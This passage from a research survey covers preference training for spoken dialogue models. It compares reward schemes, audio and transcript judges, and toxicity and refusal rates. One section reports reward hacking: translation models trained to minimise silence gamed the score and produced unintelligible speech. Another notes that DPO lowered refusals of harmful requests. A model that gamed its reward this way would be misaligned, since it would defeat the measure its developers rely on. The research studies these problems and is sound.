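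The comparison used one reward for the text of a reply and another for its speech. GLM-5, a language model, scored the text. The speech reward measured how closely the emotion matched a reference recording and the typical sound of the intended emotion. The paper's version of full-token GRPO added the two rewards and gave every token the same credit. ALPO, the paper's own method, gave the text reward to text tokens and the speech reward to speech tokens.

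The table shows results on 4,200 test exchanges recorded by human speakers, with all scores out of 100:

| Training of Step-Audio-2-mini | Meets the user's intent | Response quality | Correct emotion | Emotional similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.1 | 73.8 | 66.2 | 42.4 |
| DPO | 82.4 | 72.4 | 71.3 | 44.7 |
| Full-token GRPO | 79.7 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 48.7 |
| SFT with text-token GRPO | 77.4 | 72.9 | 62.9 | 44.3 |
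| ALPO | 81.6 | 77.8 | 71.8 | 51.3 |

Full-token GRPO beat the WavAlign recipe on all four measures, both here and with synthetic test speech. The recipe's lower emotion scores are unsurprising, because the emotion reward was based on the sound. But the recipe also scored lower on the two text measures, one of which came from a language model not used in training. On synthetic speech, the model trained with the recipe chose the correct emotion 72.9% of the time, compared with 88.1% for SFT alone, so SFT on the speech tokens did not fully prevent the voice from getting worse.

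The quality of the speech reward may explain the conflict with WavAlign. Chen and colleagues used an audio judge that ranked answers better than voices, and they acknowledge that a better-calibrated judge might have changed their findings. Lin, Zhang and colleagues instead compared speech with a known target, and their measure correlated at 0.68 with people's judgments of emotion across the test ratings. Speech tokens may benefit from preference training when the reward gives reliable information about the sound.

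The comparison covers one model and one kind of conversation, with a single training run per method. The result also depends on how faithfully the team rebuilt a competitor's method. It still rules out a general claim that adding text-token GRPO to SFT works better than full-token GRPO.

ALPO and full-token GRPO used the same rewards, which makes ALPO's advantage easier to interpret. With a shared score, giving the speech reward more weight improved emotion but lowered text quality, while ALPO improved both. Normalizing the rewards separately but still applying them to all tokens did not consistently improve results, which suggests that matching each reward to its tokens mattered. ALPO also averages its loss over text and speech tokens separately, so part of the gain could come from rebalancing the two. Five listeners rated ALPO's replies 4.72 out of 5 on 50 recorded test items, compared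 with 4.24 for full-token GRPO.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues also measured the gradients. Under full-token GRPO, the speech gradient was on average 0.69 times as long as the text gradient. WavAlign likewise found that the text gradient was larger. Under ALPO, however, the ratio was 1.12, so the imbalance depends partly on how training assigns rewards.

In the DPO experiment, each training pair contained the same reply synthesized with two different strengths of emotion, so the preference could not depend on the words. DPO improved the choice of emotion without any collapse in response quality. Arora and colleagues had used pairs with identical words in a similar way, also without the kind of damage that occurred in WavAlign.

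### Rewards for the right part of a reply

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu et al., 2025) had already improved a spoken model with a reward based on the finished audio. In its tests, the right answer depends on how the user sounds. For example, news that a mall is opening nearby calls for enthusiasm if the speaker is happy and sympathy if the speaker is angry. GRPO made responses about 10% more appropriate in content and style than SFT did. After initial training on 10 hours of example conversations, GRPO matched SFT that used five times as many hours.

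Lin, Zhang and colleagues describe this method as giving the same credit to all text and speech tokens. Their results show that training on all tokens can work with a reward that covers both words and delivery. The main comparison is with SFT, so the results do not show whether GRPO on text tokens alone would have done as well.

Text-to-speech systems are a simpler case because the user supplies the words, so a preference about delivery cannot penalize the model's choice of words. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) applies GRPO to speech tokens with a reward that combines correct words, reasonable duration, variety and natural rhythm. Samples with extreme faults, such as endless repetition or a missing end marker, are left out before the model is updated.

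Credit can also be misplaced among text tokens. Moshi's text stream controls both when the model speaks and what it says, and *HiPLEX* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates these decisions without adding anything to the network. In each 80-millisecond frame, the probability of a word is the probability of producing any word, multiplied by the probability of that word given that one is produced. If Moshi has a 30% chance of producing a word, and a 20% chance of choosing "yes" when it does, the probability of "yes" is 6%.

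Rewards for timing change the first probability, and a language model's score for the transcript changes the second. Jung and colleagues report that training on timing alone improved timing but lowered the judged quality of the replies, even though the training acted only on text. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the separated rewards made Moshi take over less often when users paused and respond faster after interruptions, while reply quality remained comparable. The separation is incomplete because both probabilities come from the same weights, so a reward for one can still affect the other.

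## Comparisons between separately built models

No published experiment appears to have applied the same preference training to both a textless model and a text-guided model. The closest substitute is a benchmark table that compares finished systems from different teams.

### Align-SLM beside models that learned from text

Lin and colleagues compared Align-SLM with Moshi and with SPIRIT-LM, whose training sequences switch back and forth between speech and text. They also listed a chain in which Whisper transcribes the story and Llama 2, a text model, chooses the ending. All scores are percentages:

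| System | Spoken StoryCloze | Topic StoryCloze | sBLIMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST 7B before preference training | 55.1 | 75.4 | 58.8 |
| Align-SLM 7B, best version | 61.1 | 86.8 | 62.3 |
| SPIRIT-LM | 61.0 | 82.9 | 58.3 |
| Moshi | 60.8 | 83.0 | 58.8 |
| Whisper and Llama 2 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 71.6 |

Lin and colleagues write that their model, Align-SLM, surpasses both approaches that use text. It leads by almost four points on Topic StoryCloze, but on Spoken StoryCloze, the harder test, its leads of 0.1 and 0.3 points are too small to mean anything. *MOSS-Speech* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives Moshi 62.7% on Spoken StoryCloze and 83.6% on Topic StoryCloze and credits the same source, so the two teams probably copied the scores of different versions. By those figures, Moshi beats Align-SLM on Spoken StoryCloze.

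Even a clear lead would be weak evidence about the effect of preference training, because only Align-SLM had received it. Before preference training, TWIST, the model Align-SLM starts from, scored 5.9 and 7.5 points below SPIRIT-LM on the two StoryCloze tests. Preference training closed these gaps, but it might have improved SPIRIT-LM as well.

The training data differ just as much. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) put TWIST's pre-training at 36 billion tokens, SPIRIT-LM's at 100 billion and Moshi's at 720 billion. For Align-SLM, they add 158 billion tokens of preference training, which presumably counts the same pairs many times. TWIST, SPIRIT-LM and Moshi also started from different text models.

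The test also involves no text guidance, because SPIRIT-LM only ranks two spoken endings and doesn't generate any text. Text could therefore have helped only through the model's training.

The chain of Whisper and Llama 2 scores more than 14 points higher on Spoken StoryCloze than any speech model in the table. Most of this lead probably comes from the enormous amount of writing Llama 2 was trained on. Working in text is evidently not enough by itself, since Higuchi and colleagues' text model, trained only on audiobook transcripts, did slightly worse on this test than TWIST.

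Text can help a spoken model in three ways. The model can inherit knowledge from training on text, it can write text while it speaks, and its preference loss can act on text tokens. TWIST, for example, uses only the first.

### What a speech model inherits from text

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024) gave the first estimates of how the linguistic ability of textless models grows with size and data. According to Maimon and colleagues, it found that textless models gain semantic ability much more slowly than text models do and would need about three times as much data. The largest model they list from that study has 823 million parameters and scored 56.7% on Spoken StoryCloze after training on 82 billion tokens.

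Maimon and colleagues then asked whether text in the training data changes this. They trained several dozen models on roughly equal parts of speech, text and interleaved sequences, in which some words of a sentence appear as text and others as speech tokens. (Interleaved training data does not make a model text-guided, because the model may still speak without writing.) In the most useful experiment, they trained two versions of the same small text model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, one with interleaved data and one on speech alone. The interleaved version was ahead on speech-only tests of meaning after 5,000 training steps, and its lead tended to grow. A third version, trained with interleaved data from random starting weights, did worse than the interleaved version that began as a text model.

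This is cleaner evidence than any comparison between systems from different teams, and it concerns only inherited knowledge, because no version generated text during the tests. However, the benefit depends on the text model. With the older and smaller OPT-125M, interleaving may need far more training steps before it helps.

The scaling results support the same conclusion. According to the earlier estimates for textless models, the best use of $2\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations was to train a model with 463 million parameters on 72 billion tokens. Maimon and colleagues got their best result at that budget from a model with 7 billion parameters trained on only 4.2 billion tokens. They suggest that a larger text model is worth the computation it requires partly because it is a better starting point.

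The final 7B SIMS model scored 66.7% on Spoken StoryCloze and 88.3% on Topic StoryCloze after training on 15 billion tokens, with no preference training. Align-SLM scored 5.6 and 1.5 points lower on these tests, but higher on grammar (62.3% against 59.8% on sBLIMP).

Part of that lead comes from SIMS having trained on synthetic stories in a single speaker's voice, the same voice used in the StoryCloze recordings. When Maimon and colleagues recorded the tests again with four other synthetic voices, SIMS's Spoken StoryCloze score dropped to 60.3%. SPIRIT-LM, in a version trained for longer than the one in the first table, got 62.8% on the new recordings, though SIMS leads it by more than five points on the original ones. Nobody has published Align-SLM's score on the new recordings. A textless model trained on enough speech can also beat SIMS, as the largest one from Higuchi and colleagues did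 on Topic StoryCloze.

The new recordings also let Maimon and colleagues present each half of a story as either speech or text. The first four rows below come from the same SIMS weights:

| Story → ending | Spoken StoryCloze (%) | Topic StoryCloze (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech → speech | 60.3 | 88.3 |
| Speech → text | 67.7 | 93.3 |
| Text → speech | 60.7 | 75.3 |
| Text → text | 72.5 | 95.7 |
| Text → text, Qwen2.5-7B before speech training | 75.1 | 97.9 |

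After hearing the same story, SIMS scores 7.4 points higher when choosing a written ending than a spoken one. Replacing the spoken story with a written one hardly helps if the ending is still speech, and it makes the score worse on Topic StoryCloze. SIMS therefore seems to be weaker at predicting speech than at understanding it. This supports letting a model write its words before it says them, although here SIMS only ranks endings and doesn't generate speech. A text-guided reply should also avoid most of the problem in the third row, because its speech repeats words the model has just written instead of continuing a written story aloud.

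### Hidden text in a model that writes none

A model may work partly in text even when all its input and output are speech tokens. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) looked for this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers to get the token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

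In a 3-billion-parameter SIMS model built on Llama 3.2, the predictions in the first layers were mostly speech tokens, those from about layer 2 to layer 25 were mostly text, and those in the last few layers were speech again. When the spoken input was "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" became detectable as text inside the network, though it was not in the audio. This internal text also contained mistakes, such as "line" for "lime".

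To find the cause, Sternberg and colleagues trained variants of the same Llama model and gave them short spoken facts. They counted how often the written form of the word being spoken was among the ten most likely tokens in any layer. This happened for 48.8% of words when the model began as a text model and a third of its training data interleaved speech with text. The figure was 3.8% when speech and text were kept separate, 0.2% with speech alone, and 2.2% when a model with random starting weights was trained on interleaved data. The effect therefore required both starting from a text model and interleaved data. It also nearly vanished when five-sixths of the data was interleaved, for reasons that remain unclear.

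Models with more of this hidden transcription also more often preferred a true spoken fact to a false one, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Sternberg and colleagues do not claim that the link is causal, and their variants differ in other ways that could affect knowledge.

The variant trained on speech alone roughly follows TWIST's recipe. If the result also holds for TWIST, Align-SLM improved a model that represented little text internally. Applying a preference loss to the speech tokens of a model like SIMS would be a different experiment, because the gradients would pass through layers that already represent words as text.

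### Speaking without writing first

MOSS-Speech is the closest to a test of whether a model with strong text training still needs to generate text while it speaks. Zhao, Xu and colleagues released it in October 2025 and presented the paper, *Towards True Speech-to-Speech Models Without Text Guidance*, at ICLR 2026. The model can answer in text, but when it answers in speech it generates only speech tokens.

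The design of MOSS-Speech began with a measurement much like Sternberg and colleagues'. In an earlier 28-layer model, the team compared the hidden states for five passages in spoken and written form. The states for the two forms grew more alike over the first 11 layers, stayed fairly similar for the next 14 and diverged in the last 3. MOSS-Speech is built on Qwen3-8B, a text model with 36 layers, and speech and text therefore share the first 32. One set of four layers then predicts text tokens, and a parallel set predicts speech tokens. Both sets start with weights from the text model.

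Training on speech can erase a text model's knowledge, so the team first froze all of Qwen3-8B and trained only the new speech parts. They then unfroze the whole model and continued training with some ordinary text mixed in. The speech data totaled about 3.9 million hours, including 1.6 million interleaved with transcripts in chunks of three to six seconds.

The paper presents the split and the freezing as equally critical, but its own ablation favors freezing. MMLU is a written test of general knowledge:

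| Version | Spoken StoryCloze (%) | Topic StoryCloze (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55.8 | 77.1 | 61.0 |
| Split layers | 56.6 | 77.7 | 62.1 |
| Split layers and freezing | 63.1 | 85.2 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, text only | – | – | 76.6 |

The split added less than one point on either StoryCloze test, while freezing added 6.5 and 7.5. The team did not try freezing without the split. Even the best version lost about ten points on MMLU, so it kept much but not all of the text model's knowledge.

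The last stage was SFT on about 1.5 million question-answer pairs. GPT-5 adapted the pairs for speech, and text-to-speech systems converted them to audio. The model was trained to give each answer in both speech and text. Zhao, Xu and colleagues describe no preference training at any stage, so MOSS-Speech provides no evidence for preference training on speech tokens. It does indicate how well a model can answer aloud without preference training or text guidance.

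The first four rows of the next table give the percentage of spoken questions that each model answered correctly in speech. The last two give the results when the same models answered in text:

| Model | Writes text while speaking | Llama Questions | TriviaQA | Web Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | No | 21.0 | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Moshi | Yes | 62.3 | 22.8 | 26.6 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Yes | 65.7 | 43.2 | 38.3 |
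| MOSS-Speech | No | 63.7 | 28.8 | 36.7 |
| GLM-4-Voice, answering in text | – | 74.3 | 45.9 | 39.2 |
| MOSS-Speech, answering in text | – | 77.3 | 45.2 | 45.9 |

MOSS-Speech beats even the text-guided version of Moshi on all three sets, so a model can give accurate spoken answers without generating text. The MOSS-Speech team claims performance comparable to text-guided systems. Compared with GLM-4-Voice, this is true on Llama Questions and Web Questions, where the scores differ by 2.0 and 1.6 points, but not on TriviaQA, where MOSS-Speech is 14.4 points behind.

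Comparing each model's spoken answers with its own written answers is more informative, because the model and its knowledge stay the same. On TriviaQA, MOSS-Speech drops from 45.2% in text to 28.8% in speech, a loss of 16.4 points, or more than a third of its text score. GLM-4-Voice loses only 2.7 points. On Web Questions, MOSS-Speech is 6.7 points ahead of GLM-4-Voice in text but slightly behind in speech. Its stronger text model seems to make up for part of what it loses by not generating text before speech.

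Moshi's accuracy roughly triples with text guidance, consistent with the poor results of Step-Audio-AQAA's speech-only format. But Zhao, Xu and colleagues copied Moshi's figures from earlier papers and don't describe how the text-free version was trained. MOSS-Speech's results suggest that such a version can be a poor proxy for a model designed to speak without text. Writing text while speaking probably still helps models answer factual questions, by an amount that ranges from very little to a great deal depending on the questions and on how the model learned to speak.

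### An untested combination

Arranging the models by the three uses of text shows where the evidence runs out:

| Model | Training before preferences | Writes text while speaking | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align-SLM | Text model, then speech alone | No | Speech tokens |
| MOSS-Speech | Text model, then speech, text and interleaved data | No | None |
| Moshi, as trained by Wu and colleagues | Text and speech | Yes | Text tokens, with full-token versions for comparison |
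| VITA-Audio, as trained by Chen and colleagues | Text and speech | Yes | Text tokens or all tokens |

Align-SLM differs from the two text-guided models in every column, so comparing its results with theirs cannot show which preference loss is better. Applying Align-SLM's method to MOSS-Speech would be more informative. MOSS-Speech can often write an answer that it fails to say, so it should produce plenty of good and bad spoken replies to pair. A transcript judge could then reward the recordings that contain the answer.

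Developers could also use a text-token loss with MOSS-Speech, even though it speaks without text. Preference training on its written replies would change the 32 shared layers but not the four speech layers. Any improvement in the written answers might carry over to the spoken ones, or it might disappear where the TriviaQA answers do now.

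## How well transcript and audio judges agree with people

That experiment would work only if the transcript judge ranked the recordings much as listeners would. All preference training depends on similar agreement, because no loss function can correct a label that favors the worse response.

### How a recognizer changes the label

A transcription error can make the judge reject a good continuation. The rejection is fair if listeners would also have struggled to understand the speech. But if the recognizer mistranscribes an accent that people understand easily, the training pushes the model away from good speech.

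Lin and colleagues left a gap between the score thresholds for chosen and rejected continuations in Align-SLM, which gives some protection against scoring errors. In the first round, a continuation that deserved to be chosen could be rejected only if its score was off by at least two points. But an error of one point was enough to reject a mediocre continuation, and most continuations were mediocre. The version that used perplexity had no such gap, so a continuation with a badly garbled transcript would tend to be rejected because garbled text is hard to predict.

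A recognizer can also make speech look better than it is. Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already transcribed, so it may replace an unclear sound with a word that fits the sentence. If the model generates "he opened the dorb" and Whisper transcribes the last word as "door", a judge that sees only the transcript can't detect the mistake, and the mispronounced continuation may be labeled as preferred.

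Lin and colleagues worried about an extreme form of this, in which training produces noisy or nonsensical speech that the recognizer and the language model happen to score highly. As noted earlier, predicted audio quality stayed about level or rose, so the models probably did not learn to produce noise. Audio quality is weaker evidence about small repairs by the recognizer, because a clear recording of a slightly wrong word can still get a good rating. Both kinds of error could be found by comparing Whisper's transcripts with what listeners write down.

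Even a perfect transcript leaves out timing as well as tone. "I'm sorry to hear that" reads the same whether it comes immediately or after four seconds of silence.

### Ranking replies to the same prompt

GPT-4o's scores for transcripts have a correlation of 0.51 with listeners' ratings of meaningfulness. This supports Align-SLM's preference labels only indirectly, because those labels came from the much smaller Mistral 7B. The correlation also appears to pool continuations of different prompts, whereas a preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt.

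The difference matters because some prompts are easier than others. In this invented example, a judge rates two replies to each of two questions:

| Reply | People's rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, first reply | 4 | 5 |
| Easy question, second reply | 5 | 4 |
| Hard question, first reply | 1 | 2 |
| Hard question, second reply | 2 | 1 |

The judge's correlation with people's ratings over all four replies is high, at 0.8, but it ranks the two replies in each pair in the wrong order. The judge's scores reflect which question is easy, which is not useful for preference training.

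Chen and colleagues measured agreement within prompts for WavAlign. They used the VITA-Audio replies described earlier and a matching set from Kimi-Audio, with 40 prompts per model and 637 replies in all. People rated the content from the transcript alone and the sound from the audio alone. Five AI models that accept audio scored the same replies. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's, then averaged over prompts:

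| Judge | VITA-Audio, content | VITA-Audio, sound | Kimi-Audio, content | Kimi-Audio, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

For VITA-Audio, the judges' correlations with people ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 for content and from 0.09 to 0.29 for sound. For Kimi-Audio, they ranged from 0.46 to 0.70 for content and from 0.20 to 0.51 for sound. On both models, every judge agreed with people more closely about content than about sound.

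Across all of Kimi-Audio's replies, pooled over prompts, GPT-4o-Audio's scores correlated with people's at 0.66 for sound and 0.61 for content, which made it look slightly better at judging sound. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation for sound fell to 0.20, below the one for content.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how often people would agree with a judge's preference labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the rewards for WavAlign's GRPO training. If a developer used it to score eight VITA-Audio replies and paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest, people would agree with the label about 87% of the time when the judge scored content, but only about 62% of the time when it scored sound. Guessing would give 50%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures would be about 96% and 74%. These estimates assume that scores follow a normal distribution without ties.

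Part of the gap between content and sound exists because VITA-Audio's replies to one prompt sound fairly similar. People's ratings varied much less for sound than for content, and small differences are harder to rank. But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because if Gemini 2.5 Pro made equally large errors on both, its correlation of 0.50 for content would imply about 0.33 for sound, more than twice what Chen and colleagues measured. People may also disagree with one another more about voices than about content, which would limit how well any judge could agree with them. The agreement tables don't compare people with each other, so the size of this effect is unknown.

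Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored VITA-Audio's replies lower than people did, by an average of 0.66 points for content and 0.90 points for sound. A constant offset doesn't change which reply wins a pair or which ones beat their group's average. But it can affect WavAlign's adaptive weight, which depends on whether the best reply in a group scores above 3, so a harsh judge gives GRPO less influence over training than human raters would.

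### Audio judges that guess the tone from the words

An audio judge could in principle pick up everything that a transcript omits. Yang and colleagues tested this for ParaS2S with sentences whose words gave little clue to the speaker's mood, such as "I just bumped into my ex" said in a surprised or a sad voice. A good judge therefore had to use the sound.

They collected replies from five systems that combined a text model with a text-to-speech program and from three spoken dialogue models. Three people rated each reply on how well its content and style suited the user. Yang and colleagues then compared these ratings with those of gpt-audio, an OpenAI model that received the recordings, and with those of a text model that read transcripts and written labels:

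| What the judge received | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Recordings of the user and the reply (gpt-audio) | 0.62 |
| Transcripts and the user's true age, gender, emotion and sarcasm | 0.76 |
| The same, with a description of the reply's tone | 0.78 |
| The same, with an emotion label for the reply instead of the description | 0.73 |
| Transcripts, predicted labels for the user and a description of the reply's tone | 0.72 |

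The audio judge did worst, even though it had the most information. When Yang and colleagues examined its reasoning, they found that it often relied on the words, as a transcript judge would, to infer a plausible mood, and ignored or invented the vocal cues.

The second row is more surprising, since this judge had no information about how the reply sounded. Adding a description of the reply's tone improved the correlation by only 0.02. Listeners may still care about delivery. Many of the replies in the test differed in their words, and one of the eight systems gave deliberately unsuitable replies, which people rated 1.27 out of 5 on average. A judge can do well without information about the voice when the content differs this much. Ranking several recordings of the same sentence would be a harder test.

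The last row is the most realistic, because a working judge has to detect the user's tone on its own. Yang and colleagues trained the classifiers that do this on sentences that were each synthesized in several styles, so the classifiers could not infer the style from the words. When every training sentence had different words, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70. The drop was larger for emotion and sarcasm than for age and gender.

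A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's and still be far off. Given the true labels and a description of the reply's tone, the text model ranked the eight systems as people did, except for one swapped pair of neighbors. But on the emotional prompts, it gave the three spoken dialogue models an average of 3.6, while people gave them 2.5. A developer who relied on these scores would greatly overestimate how well the models responded to emotion.

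This judge was also too slow for GRPO, because each score required several classifiers and calls to a text model. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a single audio reward model to imitate its scores, using 32 replies to each of up to 10,000 prompts. The reward model can add its own errors, and it needs varied examples. When the dialogue model had first trained on only five hours of demonstrations, it produced too few good replies for the reward model to learn from, and GRPO did not improve on SFT.

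### Judges trained for spoken dialogue

A developer can train an audio model to judge instead of asking a general one for a score. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *WavReward*, built a dataset of 30,000 short spoken exchanges for this purpose. GPT-4 wrote three replies to each user message. A reply scored 1 if its content was irrelevant or incorrect, 3 if the content was good but the style was wrong, and 5 if both were right. Text-to-speech systems then produced the audio, and five experts checked and adjusted the text, speech and scores.

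They trained Qwen2.5-Omni, an audio language model, to reason about each exchange before giving a score. Its training reward depended on how close that score came to the correct one:

$$R=10\,\exp\left(-\frac{(p-g)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $p$ is the predicted score, $g$ is the correct score, and $\sigma$ here is a constant that sets how quickly the reward falls with the size of the error. A near miss therefore earns more than a wild guess. The table shows how often each judge gave the correct score. In the implicit exchanges, the user never says what tone the reply should have. The last column covers 120 recorded conversations between people and two spoken models.

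| Judge | Content (%) | Implicit exchanges (%) | Real conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 69.4 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni before training | 75.1 | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni after SFT with LoRA | 63.8 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| WavReward without reasoning | 84.2 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| WavReward | 90.8 | 74.3 | 80.8 |

WavReward did best in every test. Its reasoning made the largest difference on real conversations, where removing it lowered performance by almost 22 points. Experts who compared its scores for those conversations with GPT-4o-audio's found WavReward's more reasonable in 77% of cases.

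The result on real conversations may be easier to achieve than it looks. One of the two spoken models, LLaMA-Omni, gave mostly bad replies, and the other, Kimi-Audio, gave mostly good ones, so a judge could get many scores right by recognizing which model was speaking. That would not help in preference training, where all the replies usually come from the same model. The experiments also test WavReward only as a scorer, and a judge that is accurate on ordinary replies can still fail once a model is trained to raise its scores.

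The scoring scheme also reflects a value judgment that content matters more than delivery. Any reply with bad content gets a 1, however well it is delivered, so the scores can't help a model choose the better voice for a poor answer. If a textless model still makes many content mistakes, most of its replies might get a 1.

*SDiaReward* (2026) separates preferences about delivery from preferences about wording more cleanly. Its dataset has about 13,000 pairs. Some contrast real human speech with a synthesized version of the same words, while others contrast formal, written-style wording with a more conversational version and keep the sound consistent. Because each pair isolates either delivery or wording, the judge can't use one as a clue to the other. However, a judge trained on the pairs of real and synthesized speech could learn to detect traces of the synthesizer, which would help little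 in ranking a spoken model's replies, since all of those are synthetic.

### Training on pauses alone

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score by exploiting something the score does not measure. Chen and colleagues warn that sound is especially vulnerable, because speech can contain cues that earn it a high score even when listeners find it unnatural. An unusually clear example comes from a speech translation project whose score is simple and accurate.

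Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *NaturalFlow*, wanted to remove awkward pauses from Hibiki, a model that translates French speech into English while the speaker is still talking. Hibiki often has to wait for more French, which leaves gaps in its English. A plain transcript doesn't record them, so Lee and colleagues measured them in the audio:

$$\text{silence ratio}=1-\frac{\text{time spent speaking}}{\text{time from the first sound to the last}}$$

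Lee and colleagues ignored gaps shorter than a tenth of a second. Like Moshi, Hibiki generates a text stream with padding that keeps the words in time with the audio. They could therefore compute the DPO loss on text tokens only, even though the preference concerned sound. They left out the audio tokens because including them had made training very unstable.

Hibiki produced 32 translations of each French recording. Lee and colleagues ranked these by silence, from least to most. They took the chosen translation from the second fifth and put the first fifth, which had the least silence, among the rejected ones. They also required a difference of at least 5 BLEU points in translation quality, measured on Whisper transcripts.

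To see whether this odd rule was necessary, they trained two other versions. For one, they took the preferred translations from the fifth with the least silence, and for the other, they stopped treating that fifth as rejected. The table gives results for TED talks and for short sentences from the CVSS-C dataset. For the short sentences, the silence ratio covers only the quarter of recordings in which Hibiki paused most.

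| Version | Silence, talks | BLEU, talks | Silence, short sentences | BLEU, short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibiki | 26% | 32.9 | 24% | 30.3 |
| NaturalFlow | 21% | 33.3 | 11% | 25.3 |
| Prefers the least silence | 0% | 1.4 | 1% | 1.5 |
| Least silent fifth no longer rejected | 0% | 0.9 | 0% | 1.6 |

Both alternatives got almost perfect scores for silence because they spoke without a break, but they became useless as translators because they spoke too fast for anyone to understand. The original French speakers were silent for 23% of the time in the same talks, so a silence ratio of zero was not a sensible target.

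In the version that preferred the least silence, every chosen translation also had to have a higher BLEU score than Hibiki's average, so the individual labels were mostly reasonable and a noisy judge was not to blame for this collapse. But DPO keeps widening the gap between chosen and rejected examples even after the model's output resembles the chosen ones. If less silence is what most reliably separates them, the model can cut silence far beyond anything in the data. Including extreme cases among the rejected examples limits how far it goes.

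NaturalFlow reduced pauses in the talks without lowering BLEU, but its BLEU fell five points on short sentences, which Lee and colleagues call a moderate gap. In a test with 30 listeners, who heard clips in which Hibiki had paused a lot, 55% of the responses favored NaturalFlow and 34% favored Hibiki. Listeners also preferred NaturalFlow to a version trained without the rule, by 68% to 24%. They were judging naturalness and fluency, so their preferences are weak evidence of whether the translation was right. Checking that required a transcript, and the BLEU scores computed from it showed a collapse that was not visible in the silence ratio.

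### Judging a language without a script

Speech in an unwritten language can't be transcribed, so a transcript judge has nothing to score. Lin and colleagues propose translating the speech and scoring the translation, but they did not test this because they trained Align-SLM only on English. They cite earlier work on speech translation for a real unwritten language, which suggests that translation is feasible but not that the resulting scores would match speakers' judgments.

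Translation would probably make the recognizer's problems worse. A translator trained to produce fluent English may correct a broken sentence and so hide the grammatical mistakes that textless models often make. It could also translate two different phrases into the same English words, and Align-SLM's repetition filter would then penalize a continuation that wasn't repetitive. Coherence over several sentences might survive translation better, because it depends less on exact wording. If so, preference training could still help a model stay on topic but do little for its grammar.

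The proposal could be tested without any written form of the language. Native speakers would listen to and rank several continuations of each prompt, and researchers would compare these rankings with the scores for the translations for that prompt. Running the same test in English first would show how much of the error comes from translation, since English speech can also be transcribed directly.

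Speakers could also provide the preference labels themselves. One rating for each of the five continuations of every LibriSpeech prompt would cost about $62,000 at the rate Lin and colleagues paid their English-speaking listeners. Single ratings are noisy, and finding enough speakers of a small language may be harder than paying them. But speakers would judge the speech directly, including its grammar and tone, without a recognizer or translator.

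## What the safety measurements show

Training a model to give more coherent replies does not necessarily make it safer, because a coherent reply can still be harmful. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (2024) lists safety among the subjects that most work on speech models has underexplored. There is almost no evidence on the safety of textless models.

### Textless models

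Mistral rated Align-SLM's continuations for likelihood and relevance, and its instructions did not mention harm. Lin and colleagues report no tests of refusals or toxicity. The model's gains in coherence are therefore not evidence that preference training made it safer or less safe.

TWIST continues audiobooks, so it would continue a dangerous request as if it were a line in a story. A fairer test than refusal is how often it adds abuse to a prompt that contained none.

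The judge's criteria could work against safety. After a hostile prompt, a hostile continuation is often the most likely one, so a judge that scores likelihood and relevance may score it higher than a polite change of subject. Mistral might also give offensive text lower scores without being instructed to, and nobody has checked which tendency is stronger. The SWAG labels that Maimon and colleagues used for their textless model don't address safety either, since they identify the sensible ending, which may not be harmless.

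No published study appears to have measured harmful content in a textless model's continuations or trained against it. The closest measurement concerns SPIRIT-LM, which learned from mixed speech and text but can continue a spoken prompt in speech. *Spirit LM* (2024) used prompts from HolisticBias, a dataset covering 13 demographic categories that tends to provoke toxic output, and counted how often the continuation was more toxic than the prompt:

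| Model and mode | Toxic word count (%) | MuTox classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-LM, text to text | 1.19 | 2.69 |
| SPIRIT-LM, speech to speech | 1.06 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2, text to text | 1.22 | 2.63 |
| Whisper, Llama 2 and text-to-speech | 1.17 | 2.70 |

The word count, which relies on a transcript when the output is speech, shows no problem specific to speech. But MuTox finds added toxicity in more of SPIRIT-LM's spoken continuations than its written ones, possibly because the speech training data contained more toxic material. If so, textless models could be affected too, since they learn to speak from recordings alone.

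SPIRIT-LM had no preference training, so these figures are only a baseline. Running the same test on TWIST before and after Align-SLM's training would take little extra work, because Lin and colleagues already had the vocoder and speech recognizer and would have needed only a toxicity classifier. They could also have used the classifier to add toxic continuations to the rejected examples.

### Refusals after DPO and GRPO

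The most direct evidence about loss scope and safety comes from WavAlign. Chen and colleagues tested their models on the VoiceBench version of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The third column below shows approximately how many requests VITA-Audio did not refuse, calculated from its score.

| Training | VITA-Audio, refused (%) | VITA-Audio, not refused | Kimi-Audio, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
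| None | 94.1 | 31 | 100.0 |
| SFT | 99.2 | 4 | 100.0 |
| Full-token DPO | 65.0 | 182 | 88.5 |
| Text-token DPO | 71.3 | 149 | – |
| Full-token GRPO | 96.3 | 19 | 100.0 |
| Text-token GRPO | 96.3 | 19 | – |
| SFT, then GRPO | 98.8 | 6 | – |
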